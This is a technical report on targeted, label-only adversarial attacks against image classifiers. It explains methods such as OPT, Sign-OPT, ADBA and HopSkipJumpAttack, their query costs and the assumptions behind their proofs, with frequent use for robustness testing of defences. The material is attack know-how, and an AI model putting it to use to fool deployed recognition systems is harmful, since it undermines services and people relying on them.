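# Targeted adversarial attacks that see only the predicted label: narrow target regions and limited queries

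## What a targeted attack with only labels is

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier return a wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. For example, if the attacker chooses "dalmatian" for a photograph of a cat, the attack succeeds only if the classifier returns that label. In the hard-label version, each time the attacker submits a picture, they see only the name of the class the classifier predicts.

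A classifier is a function from pictures to labels. A digital colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The classifier, nearly always a neural network in this literature, first turns the list into one score per class. The scores are non-negative and add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. It then returns only the class with the highest score. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write the scores for a picture x as F₁(x), …, Fₘ(x) and the label as C(x), the class c for which F_c(x) is largest. The number of classes, m, is 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs used in many of this field's experiments.

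Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the scores 0.62 for "tiger cat", 0.30 for "dalmatian" and 0.08 for "bus", and returns "tiger cat". Someone alters the pixels slightly, and the scores become 0.45, 0.47 and 0.08. The label is now "dalmatian", although a person would still see a cat. The altered picture is an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term for an input that is close to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants.

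The source image is the correctly classified picture that the attacker starts with and wants to change as little as possible. The target class is the one wrong label that the attacker wants the classifier to return. A query is one submission of one picture to the classifier, and researchers measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it uses.

### How much the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its structure and all its internal numbers. The attacker can therefore compute a gradient, which lists how fast the target class's score rises or falls as each colour value in the picture changes. The attacker then knows which way to change each value and can change all of them at once.

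An attacker who sees only the model's scores cannot see the gradient but can still estimate it. If a small change to the image raises the score for "dalmatian" from 0.30 to 0.31, the attacker knows the change helped. An attacker who sees only labels gets "tiger cat" both before and after the same change, and cannot tell it from a change in the wrong direction. Many papers call this label-only setting "decision-based", which means the same as hard-label.

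Papers differ on how much outside knowledge a label-only attacker may use. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) rules out access to the model's structure, parameters, scores and training data, but gives the attacker at least one ordinary picture that the classifier already assigns to the target class (a target-class reference). *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests one method without outside help and a variant that also uses surrogate models, which are separate networks that the attacker knows completely. Both count as hard-label attacks because the classifier under attack returns only labels. But an attacker with surrogate models is much better equipped, and comparisons of query counts have to account for that.

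### Any wrong label, or one chosen label

A targeted attack succeeds only when the model predicts one specific label. Any incorrect label is enough for an untargeted attack, so 999 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes count as success.

The target region is the set of all images that the classifier assigns to the target class. An untargeted attacker can enter the region of any of the 999 wrong classes, so the shortest successful change is never longer than the shortest change that reaches one particular wrong class. If the target is chosen without regard to which classes lie near the source image, the targeted change will usually be larger. This follows from the definitions alone, so it also holds for a white-box attacker. This argument doesn't establish how many queries the search takes.

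### The formal problem

Write x for the source image, t for the target class, x′ for the altered picture and Q for the query budget, the greatest number of pictures that the attacker may submit. The problem is then:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to C(x′) = t, using at most Q queries.

The double bars stand for a distance between the two pictures. Every colour value in x′ must also stay between 0 and 1 for x′ to be a picture.

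A targeted attacker has little use for the name of the class as such and only needs to know whether it is the right one. Chen and colleagues therefore reduce each answer to a yes/no function:

φ(x′) = +1 if C(x′) = t, and φ(x′) = −1 otherwise.

Each query gives one value of φ. (Xu and colleagues use 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1, which is equivalent.) φ is the sign of a quantity that Chen and colleagues call S, the target class's score minus the highest score among all the other classes. Knowing S would help the attacker, who sees only its sign. In the invented example, with "bus" as the target, S rises from 0.08 − 0.62 = −0.54 to 0.08 − 0.47 = −0.39. The picture has come closer to success, but φ is −1 both times. The decision boundary, where S equals zero, is the surface that separates the target region from everything else.

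A correctly classified image can satisfy the constraint C(x′) = t. If t is "dalmatian", an ordinary photograph of a dalmatian does. The problem becomes an attack only because x′ must also be close to the source image. Many methods therefore start from a photograph of the target class and work back towards the source. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) shows one such run, in which a picture of a dalmatian gradually turns into a given picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people clearly see a cat with no trace of the dog, but the classifier still returns "dalmatian".

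Papers define the success of such a run differently. Yuan and colleagues fix a perturbation bound ε, the largest change they will accept, and report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attack finds an image with label t within ε of the source before the budget runs out. Chen and colleagues report the median distance after a given number of queries, as well as success rates at various bounds. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, report the share of image pairs for which the attack reduces the starting distance by a given percentage, such as 50% or 75%. An image at half the starting distance may still look very little like the source, so this success rate is not comparable to one with a fixed bound.

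### Distances as visible change

Most papers measure the change to a picture with one of two distances. The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in colour values. A limit on it restricts the total change but lets the attacker concentrate that change in a few values. The l-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single colour value. A limit on it caps the change to each value separately, so the attacker can change every value in the picture by the full amount allowed.

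Both numbers are hard to interpret until they are converted to grey levels, the steps between darkest and brightest in an ordinary image file. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size in ImageNet experiments, has d = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. Dividing an l2 distance by √d, which is about 388, gives the root-mean-square change per value on a scale from 0 to 1. This is higher than the average size of the change when some values change more than others. Multiplying by 255 converts the result to grey levels. Chen and colleagues give the same formula, although they call the unit "bits per pixel".

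The figures in the table were calculated for this report on that basis, assuming three values per pixel and a scale on which 1 corresponds to 255 grey levels.

| Distance | Picture | Change per colour value, out of 255 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| l2 of 41 | 224 by 224 | about 27 (root mean square) |
| l2 of 4 | 224 by 224 | about 2.6 (root mean square) |
| l2 of 4 | 32 by 32 | about 18 (root mean square) |
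| l-infinity of 0.2 | any size | at most 51 |
| l-infinity of 0.03 | any size | just under 8 at most |

Swaminathan and Akgün report the distances 41 and 4, rounded here, as medians for their attack on ResNet-50, a standard image network, after 1,000 and 20,000 queries. A typical change of 27 grey levels would be plain to see on a patch of clear sky, while one of 2.6 would be hard to notice. So after 1,000 queries the attack had produced the target label, but on a visibly altered picture, and it used the other 19,000 queries to make the change less visible.

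The third row shows why comparing l2 distances across datasets can be misleading. Images in CIFAR-10, a common collection of small photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels and have only 3,072 values each, so the same distance of 4 means a change about seven times as large per value.

The l-infinity bound of 0.2 that Yuan and colleagues use for ImageNet is generous, though they say it is in line with earlier evaluations. If every value in a picture moves by the full 0.2, the result lies at an l2 distance of about 78 from the source (0.2 × 388, again calculated for this report). That is nearly twice the distance of 41, at which the change is already visible. Their method moves every value by the same amount, except those that would otherwise go past black or white, so a picture that counts as a success at this bound may carry heavy, obvious noise. Their bound for the smaller CIFAR pictures, 0.03, is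 much stricter.

The l2 distance can mislead in the opposite direction. Changing sixteen colour values from 0 to 1 also gives an l2 distance of exactly 4, but it produces sixteen obvious specks instead of a faint haze over the whole picture.

### Why researchers study the setting

The setting took its present form in December 2017, when Brendel and colleagues named it and published the Boundary Attack, the first label-only method to work on large neural networks and natural photographs. They argued that real systems rarely let outsiders see scores. Later papers repeat the point; Xu and colleagues, for example, mention cloud vision services and biometric recognisers that often return only the final decision.

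This argument from realism is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thinner than its popularity suggests. Brendel and colleagues tested their attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, a company that offers image recognition over the internet. Clarifai returned scores for the classes it identified, but the researchers withheld them from the attack. They showed that labels were enough, not that labels were all an attacker could get. Real attackers also may not use this kind of search. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

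Testing is the better reason to study label-only attacks, because they can measure a model's robustness without access to its internals and can get past defences that rely on gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes gradient masking as occurring when a network's gradients are of no use for finding adversarial examples. The examples still exist, so an attack that doesn't use gradients can still find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on a similar effect, which an attacker could circumvent.

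Defensive distillation shows how a defence can hide the gradient without moving the decision boundary. The defender trains a second network on the softened scores of a first one, with a setting called the temperature turned up, and turns it back down before use. Lowering the temperature multiplies the inputs to the final scoring step, which pushes the scores to almost exactly 0 or 1 and leaves almost no gradient. According to Brendel and colleagues, the success rate of gradient-based attacks at first fell from close to 100% to 0.5%. But multiplying all the inputs by the same factor does not change which is largest, so the label stays the same everywhere and an attack that reads only labels is unaffected. In their untargeted tests, a simple gradient attack failed completely on distilled networks, while the Boundary Attack still worked. On handwritten digits, the squared size of the change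 it needed rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042. On CIFAR-10 the squared size more than doubled, which is about one and a half times the plain distance, so the defence may have helped a little there.

A useful test must also detect a defence that works. Chen and colleagues attacked networks for handwritten digits using only labels, allowing an l-infinity change of 0.3. Against a distilled network, the attack succeeded in 86% of cases with 1,000 queries and in 99% with 50,000. Against a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means learning from correctly labelled adversarial examples, it succeeded in 11.0% with 50,000 queries, and a white-box attack did no better, at 7.4%. Yuan and colleagues found a similar gap for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. With 5,000 queries, their method succeeded in 81.0% of trials on an ordinary network and in 5.7% on an adversarially trained one.

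A label-only attack gives stronger evidence when it beats a gradient-based attack than when it fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, says that an attack without gradients should almost always do worse than one with them, so a better result is strong evidence that the model is masking its gradients. A label-only attack may fail only because it ran out of queries, or because the model's labels vary at random near the boundary. According to the guide, randomised models are the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks. Chen and colleagues had this problem with a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the picture. Their search for the boundary was unstable until they loosened its tolerance, after which the attack reached 82% with 2,000 queries.

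## What one label reveals, and how distances are recovered from labels

White-box attacks usually work by minimising a loss, a number that falls as the picture gets closer to fooling the model. For a targeted attack, a common choice is −S, the highest other score minus the target class's score. Each small change that helps lowers this loss slightly, so an attacker who can compute it can tell which direction to move in.

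Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, show that such a loss becomes a step function when the classifier returns only a label. The attacker can at best assign 1 to the returned class and 0 to every other class, so the loss is 1 for every picture outside the target region and −1 for every picture inside it. Because the loss is flat on both sides of the decision boundary, methods that follow the slope downhill have no slope to use.

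### The information in a yes or no

Information theory gives a measure of how much an answer is worth. If the attacker expects a "yes" with probability p, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, and it shrinks towards zero as one of them becomes a foregone conclusion.

A targeted attacker with no idea where to look will almost always get the answer "no". When Yuan and colleagues built directions from random ImageNet pictures outside the target class, only 0.52% of them led into the target region. With p = 0.0052, the formula gives 0.047 bits per query (calculated for this report), so the attacker would need about 21 queries to learn as much as from one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. This overestimates the information per query, because Yuan and colleagues counted a direction as a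 hit if any of 200 distances along it gave the target label, and a query tests only one distance.

Queries are much more informative near the decision boundary. If the boundary is smooth, a tiny random step from a point on it lands inside the target region about half the time, so each answer provides nearly one bit of information. This is a good reason for an attack to reach the boundary first and query there.

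One bit is still far less information than a gradient contains. Suppose the attacker wanted to know only whether to raise or lower each of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture, and every pattern of ups and downs was equally likely beforehand. Any method would need at least 150,528 yes/no answers to be sure of finding the right pattern (again a calculation for this report). Attacks get by on a few thousand queries because any pattern that is good enough will do.

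### The boundary radius as an objective

Cheng and colleagues' method, OPT, gets a slope back by changing what the attacker minimises. Instead of searching over pictures, OPT searches over directions. For a direction θ, the boundary radius is the distance from the source image x at which the label first becomes the target class t:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which C(x + λθ/‖θ‖) = t.

The attacker now has to find the direction with the smallest g, the distance to the boundary. The label gave only two possible values, but g can take many. Turning the direction slightly usually changes g slightly, so g has slopes, unlike the label.

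This works even when the classifier's scores don't change smoothly. Cheng and colleagues also attacked boosted decision trees, whose scores change in jumps, so even an attacker with full access finds no gradient. OPT still reduced the average untargeted l2 distance on handwritten digits to 0.56 with about 12,000 queries.

To compute g for a new direction, OPT walks outwards from the source image in equal steps, querying at each one, until the label changes. It then finds the crossing point by binary search. The walk could be long, so the attacker starts with a direction that points at a known image of the target class, where the target label is certain to appear.

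Later directions differ only slightly from earlier ones, so OPT starts from the previous radius and moves in or out by 1% at a time until it has the boundary between two points. It estimates the slope of g by finite differences. It adds a small random vector βu to the direction, measures the new radius and forms

[(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] · u.

The fraction is the rate at which the radius grows as the direction turns towards u. One such estimate is very noisy, so OPT averages 20 of them, moves the direction opposite to their average, and repeats.

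In its first targeted tests, OPT outperformed the Boundary Attack on handwritten digits. It reached an average l2 distance of 1.77 with about 58,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 2.01 with a similar number and 1.87 with 192,000. On CIFAR-10, OPT did slightly worse, reaching 0.237 compared with the Boundary Attack's 0.221 when each used about 141,000 queries.

### What a binary search costs

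A binary search on a ray keeps one point outside the target region and one inside it. Each query tests the midpoint, which then replaces whichever end has the same answer. This halves the gap, so reaching a relative precision of η takes log₂(1/η) queries. If the boundary is equally likely to lie in either half, each query yields one bit of information, and no sequence of yes/no questions could do better.

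The attacker has to choose the precision of the search. For the l2 distance, Chen and colleagues stop HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search at a precision of d^(−3/2), where d is the number of colour values. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, that is about one part in 58 million. The search takes 1.5 × log₂(150,528) = 25.8 queries, rounded up to 26. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, it takes 18. The ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values but needs only 8 more queries per search, so the search itself scales well to large pictures.

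The method's next step depends on knowing the distance to one part in 58 million. That step tests random points around the boundary point, at only 1/d of the current distance from it. In so many dimensions, a random step runs almost entirely along the boundary, and only about 1/√d of its length goes across. The boundary point must therefore lie within roughly 1/d × 1/√d of the current distance from the true boundary. Otherwise nearly all the tests give the same result and carry almost no information.

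Another reason OPT needs precise searches is that it divides the difference between two radii by β, which Cheng and colleagues set to 0.005. If each radius is off by a small amount, the estimated slope can be off by 400 times that amount.

Starting from a bracket 1% wide, as OPT does, saves six or seven halvings. At Chen and colleagues' precision, that leaves about 20, plus two queries to find the bracket. Measuring twenty new radii for one slope estimate would then take about 440 queries, so a budget of 1,000 would allow two estimates. This report's calculation assumes that precision throughout; a looser tolerance would take fewer queries but give noisier estimates.

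### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

A year later, a group with the same first author found a way to avoid most of the searches. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) keeps g as the objective but tests only whether a changed direction is better or worse. The attacker already knows the radius g(θ) of the current direction, so they go exactly that far along the new direction and query once. If the classifier returns the target class, the new ray has reached the target region at or before that distance, so the new direction is at least as good. Otherwise, Sign-OPT counts the new direction as worse.

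The attacker repeats this for 200 random changes, adds up the changes that made things worse, subtracts those that made things better, and moves the direction against the total. Sign-OPT runs a search only after this update, to find the new direction's radius. At 26 queries per search, the attacker could have found fewer than eight exact radii with 200 queries. Using one query per change lets the attacker test many more changes, but shows only whether each one helped, not how much.

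Cheng, Singh and colleagues also tried combining the 200 answers more carefully, by looking for a single slope consistent with all of them. This performed about the same as simple addition, which suggests that addition loses little of the information.

In their targeted tests on handwritten digits, Sign-OPT needed about 12,000 queries to match the average distance of a strong white-box attack, while the other label-only methods needed more than 120,000. The saving on larger pictures is real too, but each step still rests on a very rough estimate. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, worked out how well the estimated slope lines up with the true one. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a right angle. For q queries its expected value is very close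 to

√(2q / πd).

With q = 200 and d = 150,528, the cosine is 0.029, an angle of more than 88 degrees. For a CIFAR-10 picture it is about 0.20. To reach a cosine of 0.5 on the ImageNet picture, the attacker would need about 59,000 queries for a single step (these figures were calculated for this report from their formula). Sign-OPT still makes progress because even a direction nearly at right angles to the best one lowers the objective slightly, and the attacker can take many such steps.

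Ma and colleagues also tested Sign-OPT on current kinds of network, including a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Against the transformer, the targeted attack had a mean l2 distance of 55.9 after 1,000 queries, 13.9 after 10,000 and 8.3 after 20,000. The untargeted version reached 8.6 after 5,000. By the conversion used earlier, 8.3 is a typical change of about 5 grey levels per colour value.

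### ADBA: comparing two directions at one distance

Sign-OPT compares each new direction with the current one. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares two new directions with each other, also without measuring either radius. The attacker first queries both directions at the best distance found so far, and drops them after these two queries if neither succeeds. To compare the directions, the attacker queries both at a trial distance. If only one succeeds, it has the smaller radius and the comparison ends. If both succeed, the attacker shortens the trial distance, and if both fail, the attacker lengthens it.

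The best trial distance is the median of the likely radii, where each direction has an even chance of success and each query therefore yields one bit. Half the time, one direction succeeds and the other fails, so the attacker needs two rounds on average, or four queries. A binary search to a precision of 0.001 takes about ten queries for one direction. Across six ImageNet networks, the median version of ADBA used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison.

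The argument for four queries assumes that the two radii are independent and follow the same distribution. Neither assumption is secure. ADBA makes both directions by reversing different blocks of the same parent, so they share most of their values and their radii are probably related. Wang and colleagues took a p-value below 0.000001 in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as support for matching distributions, but a small p-value in that test is evidence that the distributions differ. The measured average doesn't confirm the theory either, because it includes the comparisons that ended after two queries. It does show that the method needs few queries in practice, whatever the distribution.

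Wang and colleagues designed and tested ADBA for untargeted attacks, and its starting point doesn't carry over to targeted ones. ADBA begins by raising every colour value by the full range, which turns the picture white. The classifier is almost certain to give a white picture some wrong label, so an untargeted attack begins with a success. A targeted attack would succeed only if the classifier assigned plain white to the target class. Without a successful first distance, both new directions will usually fail at every distance, so comparing them reveals almost nothing.

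### Where the boundary radius jumps

All three methods depend on g changing gradually. Cheng and colleagues claim only that g is "usually continuous", and they illustrate this with two-dimensional drawings of untargeted attacks. An untargeted attacker starts inside the region of the correct class and has to leave it, so rays in neighbouring directions tend to exit at similar distances. A targeted attacker has to reach one particular region from outside, and a ray can miss that region.

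As a simple example, invented for this report, suppose the target region is a ball of radius 2 whose centre lies 40 away from the source image. A ray aimed at the centre enters the ball at a distance of 38. As the ray turns away from the centre, the entry point moves farther away, slowly at first, until the ray just grazes the ball at an angle of 2.87 degrees and a distance of 39.95. Both Yuan and colleagues and Ma and colleagues set g to infinity for a ray that never reaches the target region, so g jumps from 39.95 to infinity when the ray turns any further. The slope of g also grows without limit just before the jump. Real target regions aren't balls, but the same thing happens wherever a ray grazes an edge of the region and doesn't meet the target class again beyond it.

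When a new direction misses the target region, OPT's local search, which moves outwards by 1% at a time, uses about 70 queries to reach twice the previous distance and finds nothing. Sign-OPT uses only one query on a miss, which it correctly counts as a worse direction. But if the region is so thin that nearly every random change of direction misses it, nearly every answer is "worse", and the sum of 200 random changes with the same sign is just another random direction.

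A ray can also pass through the target region more than once. Suppose that along some ray the classifier returns the target class between distances 10 and 12, and again between 29 and 45. The boundary radius is 10. An attacker who knows that the picture at distance 40 has the target label runs a binary search between 0 and 40. The picture at 20 has a different label, so the search discards everything below 20, including the nearer crossing, and converges to 29. The resulting picture has the target label, so the attack hasn't failed, but the measured distance is nearly three times the boundary radius.

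The Sign-OPT paper notes in a footnote that binary search works only within a small local region, and that in general the attacker must first move along the ray in small steps. These small steps find thin slices of the target region but use up the query budget. To measure how many directions reach the target, Yuan and colleagues tested 200 distances per direction. At that rate, 1,000 queries would cover five directions.

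Multiple crossings also make a "no" less reliable than a "yes" in Sign-OPT. A "yes" at the old distance proves that the new direction is at least as good, but a "no" may mean either that the ray hasn't reached the target region yet or that it has already entered and left. In the second case the direction is better, but Sign-OPT counts it as worse. In OPT, multiple crossings can distort the slope estimate. If OPT finds the crossing at 10 on one ray and the one at 29 on its neighbour, it divides the difference of 19 by 0.005 and gets a slope of 3,800, which outweighs the other 19 estimates in the average. Ma and colleagues cap the size of the estimated slope in their own methods because finite differences sometimes produce very large ones. Such jumps would be one cause, though Ma and colleagues don't say how often they occur.

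Chen and colleagues' measurements of OPT are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. On ImageNet, the median l2 distance after 20,000 queries was 5.26 for untargeted attacks and 53.78 for targeted ones. We would expect a gap this large if g were often discontinuous, but also if the target region were merely further away. The starting point also matters. On handwritten digits after 1,000 queries, the distance was smaller for targeted attacks (4.84) than for untargeted ones (6.79), perhaps because targeted runs started from a real picture of another digit and untargeted runs from a mixture of the source image and random noise.

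### What the convergence proofs assume

Several of these papers prove that their method converges, but the proofs assume there are no jumps. For OPT, Cheng and colleagues assume that the gradient of g changes at a limited rate. They show that the number of steps needed to bring the average squared gradient down to δ² grows at most in proportion to d/δ². They add that a weaker condition is enough for a slower guarantee, with d²/δ³ steps. This condition allows g to have corners, but a small turn must still change g by a limited amount. For the ball, g violates even this weaker condition at the edge.

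For Sign-OPT, the proof in Cheng and colleagues' 2019 paper assumes a limit on the size of the gradient as well as on how fast it changes. After T steps with Q queries each, the expected size of the gradient is at most of the order of

√d/√T + d/√Q.

More steps shrink the first term but not the second. With Q = 200 and d = 150,528, the second term is about 10,600, and reducing it to 1 would take d² queries per step, or about 23 billion (calculated for this report, ignoring the constants the formula omits). The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing at the settings attackers use on ImageNet, even if g is perfectly smooth, and the evidence that Sign-OPT works comes from experiments.

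Chen and colleagues avoid g and instead make assumptions about S, the target class's score minus the highest other score. They require S to be twice differentiable, with a gradient that never vanishes on the boundary, and they prove convergence for a classifier with two classes and an attacker who knows the exact gradient. There is only one other score when there are two classes, but with 1,000 classes the highest other score may belong to "tiger cat" on one side of a line and to "tabby" on the other. S has a crease where those two scores tie, so it is not differentiable there. A target region that borders on many classes can have many such creases.

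These proofs assume a starting direction that already reaches the target region, because g has no gradient where it is infinite. In practice, attackers get this direction from a picture of the target class. Sign-OPT's targeted runs choose it using 100 such pictures. The proofs also guarantee only a stationary point, where no small turn gives a first-order improvement. Another part of the target region may be much closer to the source image, and the attacker would not know. Chen and colleagues suspected that their own targeted runs, which started from an arbitrary picture of the target class, had become trapped in a bad local minimum in this way.

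## What makes a target region narrow

With K classes, an image is in the target region only if the target class outscores all K − 1 others. The region is therefore an intersection of K − 1 sets, one for each comparison. On ImageNet, a targeted attack has to meet 999 conditions at once. An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class outscores the correct one, so its successful images form a union of K − 1 sets.

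### A linear example with four classes

A small example, invented for this report, shows how this affects distances. Suppose the attacker can change only two quantities in a picture, u and v, both zero in the source image. The network computes a raw score for each of four classes, then turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the label is the class with the highest raw score.

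| Class | Raw score | Score at the source | Distance at which it overtakes "tiger cat" | Distance at which "dalmatian" overtakes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger cat | 10 | 10 | – | 3 |
| lynx | 8 + 2u − v | 8 | 0.89 | 4 |
| dalmatian | 4 + 2u | 4 | 3 | – |
| bus | 3 − u | 3 | 7 | 0 (already ahead) |

At the source, "lynx" is 2 points behind "tiger cat". The gap closes fastest if the attacker raises u by 2 for every 1 subtracted from v. In that direction, the gap shrinks by √5 ≈ 2.24 points per unit of distance, so "lynx" ties with "tiger cat" at a distance of 2/2.24 = 0.89. No other class overtakes "tiger cat" at a shorter distance, so the untargeted distance is 0.89.

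If the target is "dalmatian", the attacker needs u to be at least 3 to beat "tiger cat" and v to be at least 4 to beat "lynx". The targeted distance can't be less than 4, the largest number in the last column, because every nearer picture fails the "lynx" condition. It is 5, because the nearest point that meets both conditions is u = 3, v = 4. The largest single distance equals the targeted distance only if the nearest point that meets that condition also meets all the others.

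Raising only u is the shortest way to make "dalmatian" score higher than "tiger cat". But beyond u = 1 the classifier returns "lynx", which stays 4 points ahead of "dalmatian" however high u goes. Within a distance of 6 from the source, 168 of the 360 degrees of direction lead to a wrong label, and only 18 of those lead to "dalmatian".

Many deep networks are linear only piece by piece. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) surveys networks built from rectifiers, units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into flat-sided pieces and computes a different linear function on each. Within a piece, the target class occupies the part where its score exceeds those of the other K − 1 classes, as in the example. The whole target region is the union of these parts, so it can bend, and the parts may not be connected.

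### Four meanings of "narrow"

Swaminathan and Akgün give a common explanation, that targeted attacks are hard because the regions of specific classes are "usually narrower and more isolated". They don't measure either property, and "narrow" could mean several things.

A narrow target region could be one that fills a small share of the input space. That would matter most to an attacker who submitted random images.

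A target region could be narrow in the sense that few directions from the source image reach it. A method that tries one ray after another would then need many queries to initialise. Even a large region can lie on few rays if it is far away.

"Narrow" could also mean that the region has a thin cross-section near the source. An attacker who had found a nearby picture with the target label could then change it only slightly in most directions before it lost the label. A long region that tapers toward the source would be narrow in this sense even if it were very wide at the other end.

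Finally, the region could have sharp corners. Where two faces meet at right angles, as at u = 3, v = 4 in the example, only a quarter of tiny steps lead into the target region, compared with half on a smooth boundary. Where k perpendicular faces meet, the share is 2^(−k), which is 1 in 32 for five faces and about one in a million for twenty. By the formula for the information in an answer, a random test at a five-faced corner gives about 0.2 bits (calculated for this report). In practice, the faces need not be perpendicular. If the same change to a picture lifts the target class above two similar dog breeds, the second condition rules out little that the first allows.

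Corners make targeted attacks harder but untargeted attacks easier. If the source class is an intersection with k perpendicular faces meeting at a corner, all but a fraction 2^(−k) of an untargeted attacker's possible tiny steps from that corner succeed. In a linear classifier, the shortest untargeted change normally ends on a single face, because the attacker can stop at the first boundary, but the shortest targeted change often ends at a corner, where several conditions are only just met.

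### Random directions and the best direction

Even a region with no corners and an unlimited cross-section can be very hard to hit at random. Suppose its boundary is flat and lies at distance D from the source in a d-dimensional input space. The shortest route follows the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Only about 1/√d of a random step lies along the normal, so an attacker who picks a direction at random has to go about √d times as far.

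Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this in *Robustness of classifiers* for flat boundaries and for boundaries that curve little enough. They also covered an attacker who picks m random directions and finds the best combination of them. The change this attacker needs is only √(d/m) times as long as the best possible one, or ten times as long when m is 1% of d. In their untargeted tests on four networks, with 1,000 images each, the average distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction for values of m down to 1% of d.

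For an ImageNet picture, √d is 388. That is also the greatest possible l2 distance between two such pictures, since every colour value must stay between 0 and 1. A boundary at an l2 distance of 4, a barely visible change, would typically be about 1,550 away along a random direction, so colour values would leave the allowed range long before the picture reached it.

Almost every random direction can miss a target region even when the region isn't narrow in cross-section. Suppose the region lies behind a flat boundary at distance D, and the attacker moves every colour value up or down by the same amount r, with the signs chosen at random. If the boundary's normal is spread over many colour values, the distance moved along it is r times a number that follows the standard normal distribution, whatever the size of the picture. With r no larger than 1, the attacker crosses the boundary only if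 that number is greater than D. For D = 4, this happens for about one sign pattern in 32,000 (calculated for this report, ignoring the limits on colour values).

The same kind of region looks very different when many directions are searched together. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through CIFAR-10 images that did not belong to the target class. Within each slice, they used gradients to look for a point that the network confidently assigned to the target. Two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space, so the smallest slice that reliably meets a region gives an estimate of the region's effective dimension. For every CIFAR-10 class, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach a typical target-class probability of 50%, so they put the effective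 dimension at more than 3,000 out of 3,072.

This is a serious objection to the idea that target regions are small, but it doesn't mean that a label-only attacker can find them easily. A round cone with its tip at the source and an effective dimension of exactly 3,000 would open to about 81 degrees on every side of its axis, but in 3,072 dimensions it would contain only about one random direction in 10^17 (calculated for this report). Fort and colleagues found their points by following gradients, with no limit on distance.

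### How many rays reach the target

Yuan and colleagues measured most directly how many directions lead to a target. They took 5,000 correctly classified source images from each of three datasets and chose a random target class for each image. They built a direction from a second picture by raising each colour value where that picture was brighter than the source and lowering it where it was darker. They changed all the values by the same amount and counted a direction as a hit if any of 200 amounts between 0 and 1 gave the target label.

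| Dataset and network | Hits, using a non-target picture | Hits, using a target-class picture | Wrong classes met per ray | Distance of a flat boundary with the same non-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 21.5% | 38.7% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 11.9% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.52% | 10.1% | 5.2 | 2.6 |

The last two columns were calculated for this report. The average number of different wrong classes along a ray is the non-target rate multiplied by K − 1, if the targets are drawn evenly and the choice of second picture makes little difference. The boundary distances assume random sign patterns, one flat face and no limits on colour values.

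The larger number of possible target classes can explain most of the fall from 21.5% to 0.52%, even if target regions do not become much narrower as the number of classes grows. The rays in fact met more wrong classes on the larger datasets. If every ray left the source region and met exactly one wrong class, the rates would still fall from 11% to 1% to 0.1%.

The rates also don't distinguish a narrow target region from a distant one. Single flat boundaries at l2 distances of 0.8, 1.8 and 2.6 would produce the same three non-target rates, so a rate of half a per cent doesn't require thin passages or corners. These distances are only an illustration, because they assume random sign patterns, and neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to be alike.

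A target-class picture raised the hit rate by a factor of 1.8 on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and about 19 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain because the 0.52% hit rate comes from only 26 hits in 5,000. With so few hits, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.35% to 0.76%.

About 90% of the ImageNet directions built from target pictures missed the target region. These were sign directions, which give only the sign of each colour value's change and not its size. A straight line from the source to a target-class picture always reaches the target region, but a sign direction leads somewhere else, and by the far end of the scan every colour value has reached 0 or 1. The high miss rate therefore applies only to sign directions.

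The datasets differ in more than class count. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have pictures of the same size, and Yuan and colleagues attacked the same type of network on both, but the CIFAR-100 network was less accurate (79.9%, against 95.2% for CIFAR-10). The ImageNet attacks used a different network and much larger pictures. Isolating the effect of class count would require training networks on the same pictures with the labels grouped into fewer or more classes.

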